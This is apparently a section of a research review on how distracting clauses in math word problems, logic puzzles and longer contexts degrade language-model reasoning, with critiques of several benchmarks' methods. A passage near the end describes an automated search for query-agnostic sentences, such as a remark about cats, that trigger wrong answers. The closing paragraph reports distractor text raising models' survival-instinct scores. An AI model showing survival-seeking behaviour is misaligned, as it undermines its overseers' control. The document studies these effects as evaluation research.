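A replication in March 2026 tried to separate fair clauses from doubtful ones. Apple had not released GSM-NoOp, so the replicators built their own version. They took 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems, ten from each template, and had Claude Opus 4.6 write a clause with a number in it for each. They showed it the three examples in the Apple paper and asked it to avoid ambiguity. This produced 945 usable clauses.

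GPT-5.5 then labelled each clause as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or actually relevant. It labelled only 117 of the 945 (12.4%) truly irrelevant. The replicators tested three models on all 945 problems and on the 117 alone: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and the version of GPT-4o that was current when the Apple paper appeared. On the full set, accuracy fell by roughly as much as Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported. On the 117, it fell by 0 to 2 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The replicators concluded that it was reasonable for the models to treat the extra facts as possibly relevant.

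One clause that passed the audit, "In February, Luis had taken 3 unpaid days off", appears in a problem about a later period. Another describes a 15% discount for buying at least 50 anchors, but the customer buys fewer. In a third, four of the boys are siblings of some of the girls, which does not affect any count. A model that used every number in the text, or multiplied whenever the text mentioned a discount, would fail on these problems. The small drop is therefore good evidence that these three models, including GPT-4o, do not follow such crude rules.

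One clause that the audit rejected says that, after a review, three shots by a basketball player called Qasim were "confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers". Suppose Qasim had scored ten three-pointers, for 30 points. After the review he has seven three-pointers and three two-pointers, so the natural answer becomes 27, and a model that still gives 30 is probably wrong. We can see this without a theory of conversation because the clause directly contradicts a number used in the original solution.

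The kiwi clause, by contrast, does not change how many kiwis Oliver picked, and a reader gets 185 only by adding an assumption about why the questioner mentioned their size. By the standard of a careful human reader, the basketball clause is not a valid distractor, while the kiwi clause is a defensible but debatable one. Results from basketball clauses should therefore not count against a model, and those from kiwi clauses should, though less than the press coverage suggested.

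The audit also rejected some clauses that look harmless, such as one saying that the goods were on sale for €12 each last month and another that last season's bags held 8 kg. Most people working out a bill would use today's price. These clauses resemble the one in the inflation problem, which o1-preview plainly got wrong, so excluding them may have removed some real errors.

### How much the audit settles

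With only 117 problems, the replication could easily have missed a small drop. If a model's accuracy is 95%, the margin of error is about 4 points either way, and it is wider if several problems come from the same template. But the sample is large enough to rule out the old result for clauses of this kind, because a drop of 32 points would have produced about 37 extra wrong answers.

The replicators also had Claude Opus audit the clauses, and it kept 36% of them, about three times as many as GPT-5.5. They measured the agreement between the two auditors with Cohen's kappa:

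κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The two auditors scored 0.32, which is low, but this may largely reflect a difference in strictness. If the figure refers to the choice between keeping and rejecting a clause, chance agreement is 0.124 × 0.36 + 0.876 × 0.64, or about 0.61. Even if Opus had kept every clause that GPT-5.5 kept, κ could not have exceeded 0.40. A value of 0.32 would mean that Opus kept roughly 100 of GPT-5.5's 117. The drop was also indistinguishable from zero on Opus's larger selection, so the main result does not depend on using the stricter auditor's choices.

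A more serious problem is that both auditors are language models. If GPT-5.5 itself tends to subtract small kiwis, it will label the kiwi clause ambiguous, and the audit will remove it. Any other model with the same tendency will then look robust on the clauses that remain. If GPT-4o lost 32 points on the whole set and none on the 36% that Opus kept, it must have lost an average of 50 points on the rest. One would expect this pattern whether the auditors had picked out the unfair clauses or the ones most likely to mislead models. Labels or answers from people could distinguish the two explanations, but the replication includes neither.

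In *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, Qu and Gomes (2026) had people choose the clauses, and these still misled Llama-3.3-70B more than neutral filler did. The effect is therefore less likely to come entirely from ambiguity, at least for that model.

The scoring may also have counted sensible replies as errors. Following the Apple paper, the replicators scored only the last number in each response. A model that answered 190 and then added that the total would be 185 without the small kiwis would therefore be marked wrong, although many readers would consider this the best possible answer.

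The replication also does not show what share of Apple's clauses were doubtful. The replicators argue that their full set must resemble Apple's because it caused a similar drop, but very different sets can cause the same drop. A set of valid clauses that each mislead a model 32% of the time lowers accuracy about as much as a set in which 32% of the clauses change the answer and the model handles the rest perfectly. Only the original clauses could settle this, and Qu and Gomes confirm that those clauses are still unreleased.

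In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues reply to the statistical objections that Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024) raised in *Towards more rigorous evaluations*. Their reply doesn't discuss whether NoOp clauses are ambiguous.

On balance, the replication substantially weakens the original conclusion for strong models. GPT-4o can evidently ignore a number when it is clearly irrelevant, so its 32-point drop is poor evidence that it generally can't tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones. The evidence of such an inability is stronger for the small models of 2024, because eight examples of how to treat such clauses did not help them.

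### Writing distractors that leave the solution unchanged

Good clauses are hard to write. Opus 4.6 had instructions to avoid ambiguity, but GPT-5.5 still rejected almost nine in ten of its clauses in the audit. The difficulty is that a clause must seem relevant enough to the question that a model might use it, but must not affect the answer.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative LLM-Based Generation and Refinement of Distracting Conditions in Math Word Problems*, divide the work into five steps, with GPT-3.5-turbo doing both the writing and the checking:

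1. Given a GSM8K problem and its solution, the model adds one irrelevant condition without changing the solution or introducing a new story.
2. It checks that the condition brings in a new number or numerical relationship, and not just a description such as the colour of a bicycle.
3. It checks that the new problem is harder than the old one.
4. It checks that the condition fits the story and concerns things already in it, and that it avoids words of contrast such as "but" and "though".
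5. It checks that the condition doesn't change the reasoning, make a pronoun ambiguous or give itself away with a phrase like "but he doesn't buy any".

If a condition fails, the model is told what was wrong and tries again. The rule against words of contrast would exclude the kiwi clause as Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote it. Without "but", the clause would give readers less reason to subtract the small kiwis.

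The method can produce good distractors. In one problem, Albert buys two large pizzas with 16 slices each and two small ones with 8 slices each, and eats them all. The added condition is that a medium pizza has 12 slices. It fits the story and includes a number that a model might use, but Albert has no medium pizza, so the answer is clearly still 48. In another problem, Tina works ten-hour shifts, and the added condition is a deduction for shifts of less than four hours. Like the bulk discount on anchors, the deduction has a requirement that isn't met in the problem, so a tester can rule it out without guessing at anyone's intentions.

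The checks also caught some real mistakes. In one problem, Betty needs $5 more to buy a wallet, and an added sentence gave her another $2 from her grandparents, which would have lowered the answer to $3. In another, the condition gave a car salesman 12 bonus points, at one point for every two cars sold. That implies about 24 cars, but the problem has him selling 27.

However, a similar contradiction appears in one of the paper's examples of a successful problem. Mark has 10 yellow flowers, 80% more purple ones, and a quarter as many green flowers as yellow and purple together, for a total of 10 + 18 + 7 = 35. The added condition gives him half as many trees as flowers, or 17.5 trees. The answer is still 35, but a careful solver who noticed the half tree might change a correct calculation.

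Yang and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B on the finished problems, and its accuracy fell from 62.0% to 40.2%. On an earlier set with machine-written distractors, it scored 56.3%. They take the larger drop as a sign of higher quality, but a flawed condition can also lower the score. Had the sentence about Betty's grandparents been kept, every model that calculated correctly would have been marked wrong on that problem. They also argue that the solutions need no further verification, because the instructions require the new problem to keep the old solution, but Betty's extra $2 shows that a model can break that instruction.

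A tester who wants to measure validity has to do so separately from difficulty, for example by checking that people still reach the original answer to the altered problems. The tester can also generate the problem from a diagram of which quantities depend on which, as *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) does for GSM-DC, so that every quantity outside the path to the answer is irrelevant by construction.

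## Synthetic problems in which every irrelevant fact is controlled

A problem can be built from a graph, a diagram whose arrows show which facts follow from which. This avoids arguments like the one about the kiwis. It also lets a program check a model's working against the graph line by line and find mistakes that don't show in the final answer.

### The insect that is not a vertebrate

*Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (Saparov and He, 2022) introduced PrOntoQA, a set of logic problems. In each problem, the model is given facts about a chain of categories and must decide whether a statement about one individual is true or false. For example, it might be told that Sally is a cat, every cat is a mammal, and every mammal is a vertebrate, and have to decide whether Sally is a vertebrate. The model is meant to infer first that Sally is a mammal, and then that she is a vertebrate.

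Without distractors, a model can use a much quicker method. The property in the question appears in exactly one of the listed facts, so the model can look for "vertebrate" and check whether "not" comes before it. If the text says "Every mammal is a vertebrate", the answer is "true", and the model doesn't need to work out what Sally is. InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, answered these problems almost perfectly, and Saparov and He attribute this to the shortcut.

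PrOntoQA removes this shortcut by adding a sentence such as "Every insect is not a vertebrate", where insects are a new category unconnected to Sally. The text then contains the property both with and without "not", so a model can no longer find the answer by checking which form appears. Every PrOntoQA problem includes such a sentence, which is meant to make the score meaningful rather than to measure a drop in accuracy.

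A model could still use a more elaborate shortcut to get the right answer without following the chain. The added category is unconnected to the others, so it appears in only one sentence, while mammals appear in two. The model could choose the statement about vertebrates whose category is mentioned more often.

Checking the model's reasoning steps guards against this. Saparov and He wrote a program that translates each sentence of a chain of thought into logic and tests whether it follows from the facts and earlier steps. The program also identifies *misleading* steps, which are usually valid but lead away from the answer. For example, if the question is whether Fae, a carnivore, is herbivorous, the conclusion that Fae is a mammal is valid but useless.

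On the five-step problems with invented categories such as "wumpus", 93.2% of InstructGPT's steps were valid applications of the rules. When its proofs failed, the first mistake was most often a valid step that led away from the answer. In one problem, Alex is a zumpus, and the question is whether Alex is hot. The model correctly inferred that Alex is a dumpus. Dumpuses are not hot, but the model didn't use that fact and went on to infer that Alex is a vumpus and then a numpus. No listed fact led any further, so it invented a link and eventually answered "true". The added distractor, "Every yumpus is hot", never appeared in its working. The model was misled by irrelevant facts further along the same chain.

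Voting, the most effective remedy on GSM-IC, made little difference here. Saparov and He sampled 40 chains of thought per problem, weighted them by probability and chose the proof with the most weight. In the hardest setting, 56% of the chosen proofs were correct, compared with 54.5% for a single attempt. Voting couldn't correct some of the failures because the model had given the wrong proof a higher probability than the right one.

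### Judy's mother

When several facts could be used in the next reasoning step, a model may choose one because of its wording or position. Aoki, Kudo and colleagues (2024) tested this in *First Heuristic Then Rational* with problems like this one. Peggy has 5 apples, Walter has 2 more than Peggy, Judy's mother has 3 fewer than Peggy, and Judy has 2 more than Walter. How many does Judy have? The shortest solution calculates Walter's apples (5 + 2 = 7) and then Judy's (7 + 2 = 9). The fact about Judy's mother is a distractor, but it contains the name "Judy", which is also in the question.

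They first added distractors to 76 GSM8K problems. The basic distractor was a copy of a sentence from the problem, with a random new person and a new number. In other versions, they replaced this person with a relative or neighbour of the person in the question, moved the sentence closer to the beginning, or used a negated sentence instead. The table gives the percentage of problems in which each model used the distractor in its working.

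| Model | Random person | Name from the question | Nearer the beginning | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 18.4 | 57.9 | 19.7 | 17.1 |
| Llama-2-13B | 43.2 | 69.7 | 50.0 | 14.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 35.5 | 67.1 | 36.8 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4 | 21.1 | 35.5 | 22.4 | 21.1 |

The shared name had a large effect on all four models, whereas GSM-IC gave only weak evidence of such an effect. The effect of position is doubtful, because the difference is a single problem for every model except Llama-2. Negation seems to have made Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 less likely to use the irrelevant fact, but the negated sentences also changed the subject. For example, a problem about running might have an added sentence saying that James doesn't have a certain number of apples, which models could have ignored because it was off topic.

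Using a distractor didn't always lead to a wrong answer. GPT-4 used the relative's number far more often than the random person's, yet its accuracy fell only from 85.5% to 84.2%. The count of used distractors may also be too high, because Aoki and colleagues recorded a distractor as used whenever its numbers appeared in the working. They had made those numbers by scaling ones in the original problem, so some could appear in a correct solution by chance. On fully generated problems they looked for the person's name instead, and GPT-4 almost never used a distractor.

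Their main experiment compared choices early and late in a solution. They generated five-step problems with a separate distractor for each of the three middle steps. After the step about Peggy's apples, for instance, the model could continue with Walter or with Judy's mother, since both sentences mention Peggy. Aoki and colleagues supplied the correct working up to each choice, so an early mistake couldn't affect a later one. They then calculated

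share of distractor choices = distractor choices / (distractor choices + correct choices)

A model that picked at random between the two would score 0.5. Models typically scored above 0.5 when they were far from the answer, and their scores fell as they got closer, most clearly for PaLM 2 and GPT-4. The scores above 0.5 suggest that the early distractors attracted the models, and that the models weren't simply unable to tell which fact they needed.

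Aoki and colleagues conclude that models can plan only a few steps ahead and rely on superficial cues when the answer is further away. This is plausible because, near the end of the problem, the model only has to trace one link back from the question to choose Walter, who is mentioned in the sentence about Judy. At an earlier step, it would have to trace several links. With eight neutral distractors for every tempting one, GPT-4 still chose fewer distractors as it approached the answer, but GPT-3.5 no longer did so when the tempting distractors shared a name with the question.

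### Attaching distractors to a graph

The GSM-DC problems in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* let testers set both the number of distractors and the number of necessary steps. One problem contains these relevant facts, slightly reworded:

- Arts Campus has 3 T&T Supermarkets.
- Science Park has 1 more Zion Market than Arts Campus has T&T Supermarkets.
- Arts Campus has 4 times as many Meat Markets as Science Park has Zion Markets.

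The question is how many Meat Markets Arts Campus has. Science Park has 3 + 1 = 4 Zion Markets, so the answer would normally be 4 × 4 = 16. To avoid errors with large numbers, GSM-DC uses arithmetic modulo 5, which keeps only the remainder after division by 5, so the answer is 1.

The program adds two kinds of distractors. Some are independent quantities, such as the 4 T&T Supermarkets on the Engineering Campus. Others depend on quantities already in the problem. The number of Seafood Supermarkets on Arts Campus, for example, is the sum of all three relevant quantities. No quantity in the solution depends on a distractor, so deleting the Seafood Supermarkets would leave every necessary calculation unchanged. Finally, the program shuffles the relevant and irrelevant sentences together.

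Controlling every irrelevant fact gives a stronger guarantee than checking new facts for contradictions. The generator in *LogiNumSynth* (2025) adds random facts and rules that don't conflict with the existing ones, but a compatible fact could still provide a second route to the answer. The paper therefore calls its additions "potentially irrelevant".

GSM-DC scores each solution in three ways:

- *Step accuracy* requires every equation to be correct and to use only quantities that the model has already defined.
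- *Path accuracy* requires the working to include every necessary dependency and no unnecessary quantities, whether or not the arithmetic is right.
- *Answer accuracy* requires only the correct final answer.

In one problem, GPT-4o-mini selected the right quantities but calculated 3 − 4 as 0, when the answer modulo 5 is 4. It passed on path accuracy and failed on the other two. A model that calculated the number of Seafood Supermarkets but didn't use it could have the opposite result, with the right answer but the wrong path. Path accuracy therefore penalises a model that calculates every quantity before deciding which ones are relevant.

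### How errors grow

The GSM-DC team tested six models on problems with two to five necessary steps and one to fifteen distractors, using 100 problems for each combination. With five steps, Grok-3-Beta's step accuracy fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26% to 2%. Answer accuracy also fell but stayed higher. The team reports that extra distractors did more damage when the solution was longer, and summarises the pattern with a power law:

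error rate ∝ *m*^δ

Here *m* is the number of distractors and δ depends on the number of steps. For Grok-3-Beta, δ is about 0.11 with two steps and 0.49 with five. Going from one distractor to fifteen should then multiply the error rate by about 1.3 (15^0.11) with two steps and about 3.8 (15^0.49) with five.

The larger exponent doesn't fit the step accuracies. Grok-3-Beta's error rate on five-step problems rose from 57% to 81%, a factor of 1.4, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.13. A factor of 3.8 would have raised it above 200%. The team may have fitted the formula to another measure or to part of the range, but the exponents don't predict changes in step accuracy well.

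The five-step results are also weak as a distractor test, because both models failed most of the problems that had only one distractor. Unfamiliar arithmetic may have caused some of these failures. Each added distractor also makes the text longer, and the experiment has no filler control.

In *Are Language Models Efficient Reasoners?*, Opedal, Zengaffinen and colleagues (2025) generated school arithmetic problems with several irrelevant facts, which a solver could combine into further true but useless conclusions. Models usually did better on control problems that were just as long but contained nothing irrelevant, so length alone doesn't explain the drop in accuracy.

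They also measured the efficiency of each proof:

efficiency = statements in the shortest proof / statements in the model's proof

A model that writes 12 statements where 6 would do has an efficiency of 0.5. When about half of the given facts were irrelevant, about half of the statements models derived were irrelevant too, even in solutions that reached the right answer. That is roughly the share expected from a solver that doesn't select among the facts, although models did select to some extent. They made more unnecessary deductions when the irrelevant facts mentioned the person or object in the question. Opedal and colleagues point out that following such overlaps can also help the search, since the necessary facts often share words with the question too.

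### Training on problems with distractor nodes

A program can generate any number of GSM-DC problems, so the team also used them as training data. They trained copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, on 30,000 problems with up to 15 steps and various numbers of distractors. The table gives step accuracy in per cent on new problems of the same lengths and on longer ones.

| Distractors in training | Up to 15 steps, clean | Up to 15 steps, distractors | 16–22 steps, clean | 16–22 steps, distractors |
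|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0 | 35.9 | 17.1 | 13.2 |
| Few | 67.3 | 64.8 | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| Medium | 69.4 | 65.8 | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Many | 82.3 | 78.0 | 19.9 | 18.6 |
| Mixed | 78.1 | 73.2 | 15.6 | 15.3 |

Training with many distractors cut the accuracy drop on the shorter problems from 46 points to about 4, without lowering accuracy on clean problems. The team calls these distractors "hard", but the word refers to their number. A two-step problem in this group has at least five, and a fifteen-step problem at least three. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether more tempting distractors would make better training material.

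Training with only a few distractors led to worse results on clean problems of every length than training with none. The model did much worse on the longest problems, which is hard to explain because the training problems with 11 or more steps in this group contained no distractors. The team doesn't explain this, and chance differences between training runs may have contributed.

The model that Jia and Liang retrained on AddSent had mostly learned where the distractor would be. GSM-DC shuffles its sentences, which removes that cue. But the training and test problems use the same sentence templates, so a model could still have learned patterns that would not help with problems written by people.

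The team also tried to improve the trained models by searching among possible solutions. They trained a *process reward model*, which scores partial solutions, on solutions in which a program had located the first mistake. The program labelled the steps before the mistake as good and all the later ones as bad. The solver generates several next steps, the reward model scores them, and the solver continues from the best ones.

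With distractors present, this search raised the step accuracy of the model trained on many distractors from 18.6% to 24.2% on the longer problems, but only from 78.0% to 79.5% on the shorter ones. The model trained on a medium number of distractors gained the most, 6.3 points, from a starting accuracy of 7.2%. These gains may not come from better resistance to distractors, because the reward model penalises wrong arithmetic as well as irrelevant quantities, and the team doesn't report how the search performs on problems without distractors.

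Other signals can also teach a model which steps are useful. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A\* Post-Training*, Opedal, Re and colleagues (2026) trained small Llama models on records of A\* searches, then rewarded them for good steps. A\* is a standard search method that always continues from the statement with the lowest total of cost so far and estimated cost still to go. On ProofWriter, a set of logic puzzles in simple English, a model with 3 billion parameters went from almost no correct proofs to 93.5%. DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model given solved examples in its prompt but no special training, scored 79.6%. Rewarding correct proofs alone gave the highest accuracy, while the signals from A\* gave a better balance between accuracy and avoiding unnecessary steps.

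### When the model writes the graph

In GSM-DC, the graph exists before the problem, whereas DAGGER, Al Nazi and colleagues' method for Bangla word problems, requires the model to write the graph itself.

In one problem, Jean has 30 lollipops, eats 2, and packs the rest into bags of 2. The text adds that a shop is selling 50 lollipops, Jean's sister has 18, and a friend eats 3 a day. The correct answer is (30 − 2) / 2 = 14 bags. Gemma 3 12B, using an ordinary chain of thought, labeled the friend's lollipops irrelevant but added the sister's and the shop's, and answered 48. The DAGGER model listed all six numbers, marked the 50, 18 and 3 as distractors, and connected only the other three to the final result.

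The program that computes the answer uses only the connections and ignores these marks, so an unconnected number has no effect whether or not the model has marked it. The marks can therefore help only by changing how the model builds the graph. Perhaps marking the sister's lollipops as irrelevant makes the model less likely to connect them, which would explain why the marks helped mainly on problems with distractors.

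DAGGER also differs from GSM-DC in its training, which made models more resistant to distractors while including few of them. GPT-4.1 wrote the example graphs for problems without added distractors. These problems contained an average of 0.21 irrelevant quantities, compared with about 2.7 in the altered test problems. Reinforcement learning then rewarded graphs that had a valid format, ran successfully and gave the right answer.

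The format alone helps less. When Al Nazi and colleagues simply prompted GPT-4.1 to write a graph, it solved 69.2% and 65.2% of the problems with distractors in two collections, compared with 64.9% and 63.2% with a chain of thought. Differences of this size are hard to interpret, because changing the chain-of-thought prompt moved the same model's score on a set of English problems from 78.4% to 89.6%. Asking for a Python program gave only 56.0% and 49.6%. About 95% of the programs ran, but a program that runs can still include an irrelevant number in its calculation.

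### Control and naturalness

When problems are generated, the relevant facts are known, but the software that checks the working can still be wrong. One published example from the training of GSM-DC's reward model is a problem about numbers of cells in different parts of the body. The checker marks one quantity as unnecessary, although two calculations leading to the answer use it, and then labels every later step as bad.

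The larger drawback is that the texts are unlike anything people normally write. Another GSM-DC problem describes the aortic valves of hippopotamuses and asks how many organs a tropical dry forest has. One two-step problem has 16 sentences, 14 of them irrelevant. A reader soon stops assuming that every sentence has a purpose, so the pragmatic objection to the kiwi problem has little force here. For the same reason, GSM-DC is weak evidence of how a model treats a single plausible remark in an ordinary question. *LogicGraph* (2026), which generates logic problems with a known set of shortest proofs, acknowledges a similar gap between its problems, which exclude ambiguity and probability, and real reasoning, which often involves them.

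On PrOntoQA, InstructGPT did much better when Saparov and He used real categories and true facts instead of invented ones, and its accuracy no longer fell when problems went from three steps to five. The model could skip steps by using facts from its training. Scores on familiar subjects may therefore overestimate how well a model reasons, but problems about invented categories such as wumpuses may underestimate how well it handles subjects that are familiar.

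Natural problems can contain flaws whose effects look like distraction. In one of the Bangla problems, Pancho walks 20 miles a day and, "except for weekends", 10 miles. The added distractors give the time he spends walking. Qwen 3 8B repeated its reasoning until it ran out of space, and Al Nazi and colleagues partly blame the distractors. But the quoted working is mostly about the two distances. The intended answer, 120 miles, assumes that Pancho walks 20 miles on each weekday and 10 on each day of the weekend, but as the problem is worded, he walks 10 on weekdays.

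## Models that reason at length before answering

Qwen 3 8B, which ran out of space while working on Pancho's walks, is a *reasoning model*. Developers train such models, largely through reinforcement learning, to write out working, often thousands of tokens long, before they answer. This lets them try an approach, check it and start again, which a model that answers at once can't do. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) uses the term *test-time scaling* for methods that put more computation into answering without changing the model's parameters. Longer working and the vote over 20 answers that helped on GSM-IC are both examples.

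Reasoning at length could help with distractors because it gives the model time to identify a number as irrelevant. On problems with Apple's NoOp clauses, the early reasoning model o1-preview kept more of its accuracy than GPT-4o. But each pass over the text also gives a model another chance to use the irrelevant number.

### Counting two fruits

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which longer reasoning makes models less accurate. A typical question begins "You have an apple and an orange", continues with one to five distractors, and ends by asking how many fruits you have. The answer is always 2. In a set called Misleading Math, the distractors are statements with numbers, such as probabilities. In Misleading Python, they are pieces of code that suggest other ways of counting. Each set has 2,500 questions.

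One question asks how many games you have if you have a board game and a video game. It adds a 13% probability that they are imported and a 61% probability that they came from certain friends. Another friend thinks it highly unlikely that you have more than 38 games and highly likely that the number is even. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4 listed all these facts and answered 2. With a reasoning budget of 16,384 tokens, it considered 2 more than once but kept returning to the percentages. It finally multiplied 13 by 2 and answered 26, which is even and less than 38.

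The friend's remarks are imperfect distractors because they concern the total, and someone who has a board game may have others too. A careful reader might therefore answer "at least two", but nothing in the question supports 26.

Gema and colleagues varied the length of the reasoning in two ways. In one setup, they gave the model a token budget in the prompt and told it to use all of it. In the other, they set no budget and ranked five answers to each question from shortest to longest. The table shows how accuracy on Misleading Math changed as the reasoning grew longer.

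| Models | With a set budget | Without a budget |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 | Fell | Fell |
| o3-mini and o3 | Stayed near 100% | Stayed near 100% |
| o4-mini | Rose with several distractors | Fell with several distractors |
| Qwen3-32B and QwQ-32B | Rose, then levelled off | Fell |
| DeepSeek R1 | No clear trend | Fell sharply |

Opus 4 fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%. With five distractors and no budget, R1 fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest. OpenAI's o3 was stable, but it wrote less than the other two. On Misleading Python, o3 improved with longer reasoning but still scored lower than Opus 4, which had dropped to about 80%.

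The results without a budget don't show whether longer reasoning causes errors. A model that has difficulty with a percentage will probably write more before answering, so its longest answers could be its worst even if the extra writing did no harm. When the prompt set the length, the Qwen models and R1 showed no decline, which suggests that this difficulty explains much of their decline without a budget. The three Claude models declined in both setups, so there is stronger evidence that longer reasoning made their answers worse.

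Gema and colleagues saw a similar pattern in logic puzzles. When no reasoning budget was set, all nine models did worse in their longer answers. The researchers report this trend across puzzle sizes, although the largest puzzles contain no distracting clues.

Telling a model to use every token might itself mislead it by suggesting that the question is harder than it looks. Gema and colleagues therefore also tried a prompt saying that the model didn't need to use the whole budget. On Misleading Math, the Claude models still became less accurate as they reasoned for longer. This happened to Sonnet 3.7 even with one distractor, but to Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 only with several.

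The easiness of the questions also favours a decline. Suppose that, each time a model reviews the problem, it abandons a right answer with probability *a* and recovers from a wrong one with probability *b*. After many reviews, its accuracy approaches

long-run accuracy = *b* / (*a* + *b*)

If *a* is 0.02 and *b* is 0.10, this is about 83%. Longer reasoning then lowers the accuracy of a model that starts at 100% and raises the accuracy of one that starts at 50%. When the prompt allowed little or no reasoning, the models answered almost all the Misleading Math questions correctly, so longer reasoning could do little to raise their accuracy.

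The subject of the distractors made a large difference. When Gema and colleagues replaced the probabilities with remarks about philosophy, cognitive biases or the alignment of language models, some of which proposed a wrong total, accuracy fell by no more than about two points as reasoning got longer. They also used the hardest GSM-IC sentences, which share the problem's topic, mention a related person and contain a number in the same range as the problem's. Claude Sonnet 4, o4-mini and o3 showed no decline on these, but their reasoning stayed under 1,000 tokens, which may have been too short for a decline to appear.

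Sometimes the original question misleads a model more than the distractors added to it. In one variant, there is a 50.7% chance that at least two people in a room of *n* people share a birthday, and the model is asked how many rooms there are. The answer is 1, but models often recognised the birthday paradox and tried to solve that instead. With a set reasoning budget, adding distractors tended to raise accuracy, most clearly for o3. Gema and colleagues think the extra sentences made the paradox harder to recognise.

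Longer reasoning can also change how much weight a model gives to facts that all seem relevant. In another task, models predicted students' grades from their daily habits. Hours of study had a correlation of 0.73 with the real grades, but as Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study and more on sleep and stress. For a student whose grade was 7.3, Opus 4 predicted 7.2 without reasoning, 6.7 with a budget of 1,024 tokens and 5 with 16,384. Giving the model examples of other students with their grades largely corrected this. However, hours of sleep are not a valid distractor, because a careful reader could expect them to affect grades.

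### A sentence about cats

Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, searched for sentences that would mislead reasoning models when added to any mathematics problem. Reasoning models are slow and expensive to query, so the researchers tested candidate sentences on DeepSeek V3, a related model that doesn't reason at length. GPT-4o proposed an addition to a problem and revised it up to 20 times, stopping when V3 gave a wrong answer. This worked for 574 of the 1,618 problems that V3 had solved, and 114 of the altered problems also misled DeepSeek R1. When people checked the problems that had misled R1, only 60% still had their original meaning.

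Rajeev and colleagues chose three of the valid ones, all sentences that can follow any problem, and tested them on 225 problems. The table shows how many times more often two reasoning models made errors with each sentence than without it. The second is a smaller model that DeepSeek trained on R1's output.

| Added sentence | R1 | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|
| "Remember, always save at least 20% of your earnings for future investments." | 1.7 | 1.94 |
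| "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives." | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" | 2.0 | 1.24 |
| Any of the three | 3.0 | 2.83 |

According to the paper's abstract, the cat sentence more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer, but in these results it had no effect on R1 and raised the smaller model's errors by about a quarter. Rajeev and colleagues give an example from V3, which was asked for the probability of at least 10 heads in 12 coin flips if the first two are heads. The other ten flips must include at least eight heads, so the correct answer is 56/1,024, or 7/128. With the cat sentence added, V3 answered 7/32.

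R1's error rate tripled from 1.5% to 4.5%, or from about three problems to about ten. The smaller model's rose from about 2.8% to 8.0%. In the higher figures, a problem counts as failed if *any* of the three sentences led to a wrong answer, so each model had three chances to fail. If 1.5% is the error rate of a single run, three independent runs without any distractor would produce at least one error on 1 − 0.985³, or 4.4%, of problems, and the same calculation gives about 8.2% for the smaller model. Errors tend to recur on the same hard problems, so the true rates without distractors would probably be somewhat lower. Even so, the extra attempts could explain much of the increase. The results for single sentences are better evidence of distraction, and they show at most a doubling from a very low rate.

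The question about 175 also differs from the remark about cats because it proposes an answer. In one geometry problem, R1 correctly found that a side of a triangle was 61 units long. With the question added, it made a mistake, ran into contradictions and eventually answered 175 because the problem seemed to suggest it. Its response grew from 2,346 to 16,420 tokens.

Responses often grew longer even when the answer stayed right. With a sentence added, 28.0% of R1's responses were more than 1.5 times as long as its response to the original problem, and 16.2% were more than twice as long. For o1, the figures were 26.4% and 9.9%. But response length also varies between runs of the same prompt, and without a baseline for that variation we can't tell how much of the growth the added sentences caused.

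### Documents, chats and tools

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested reasoning models with much longer distractors. Their test, NoisyBench, uses eleven existing datasets. Three contain questions to answer from retrieved documents, three contain hard reasoning problems, and three test for self-awareness, survival instinct and social bias. In the other two, the model uses tools to serve customers of a shop or an airline.

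Lee and colleagues tested seven models on each problem by itself, with a random document, with a random chat history, and with a *hard negative*, a misleading text that a language model had written for that question. The table shows some scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest average score without distractors.

| Dataset | Clean | Random document | Random chat | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
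| AIME 2025 (contest mathematics) | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 84.4 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 69.8 |
| MultihopRAG (several documents) | 84.0 | 81.0 | 82.8 | 33.0 |
| TauBench (shop) | 74.8 | 70.4 | 40.0 | 25.2 |
| Average of all eleven | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |

Its average therefore fell by 9% to 38% of the clean score. The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 80%, comes from a much weaker model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, whose average fell from 32.4 to 6.3 with hard negatives. Lee and colleagues average the scores using the harmonic mean, the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals. A single score near zero can pull this mean down almost to zero, and the small model scored 0.8 on the shop tasks. An ordinary average of the same scores falls from 48.5 to 26.8, a loss of about 45%.

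The large drops with hard negatives may also reflect a flaw in the test. Lee and colleagues filtered out texts that would help a model solve the problem, but an unhelpful text can still contradict the correct answer, as the false statements in MisleadQA did. Random documents and chats are less likely to do so, which makes the 12-point loss they caused on science questions harder to attribute to this flaw.

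Lee and colleagues also claim that random text is enough to make models misaligned. They cite Gemini 2.5 Pro's fall from 94.0 to 60.5 on the social bias test, but that fall came from hard negatives, and random documents lowered the score only to 90.0. Their survival instinct results support the claim better, since a random chat lowered Gemini's score from 84.4 to 53.7.

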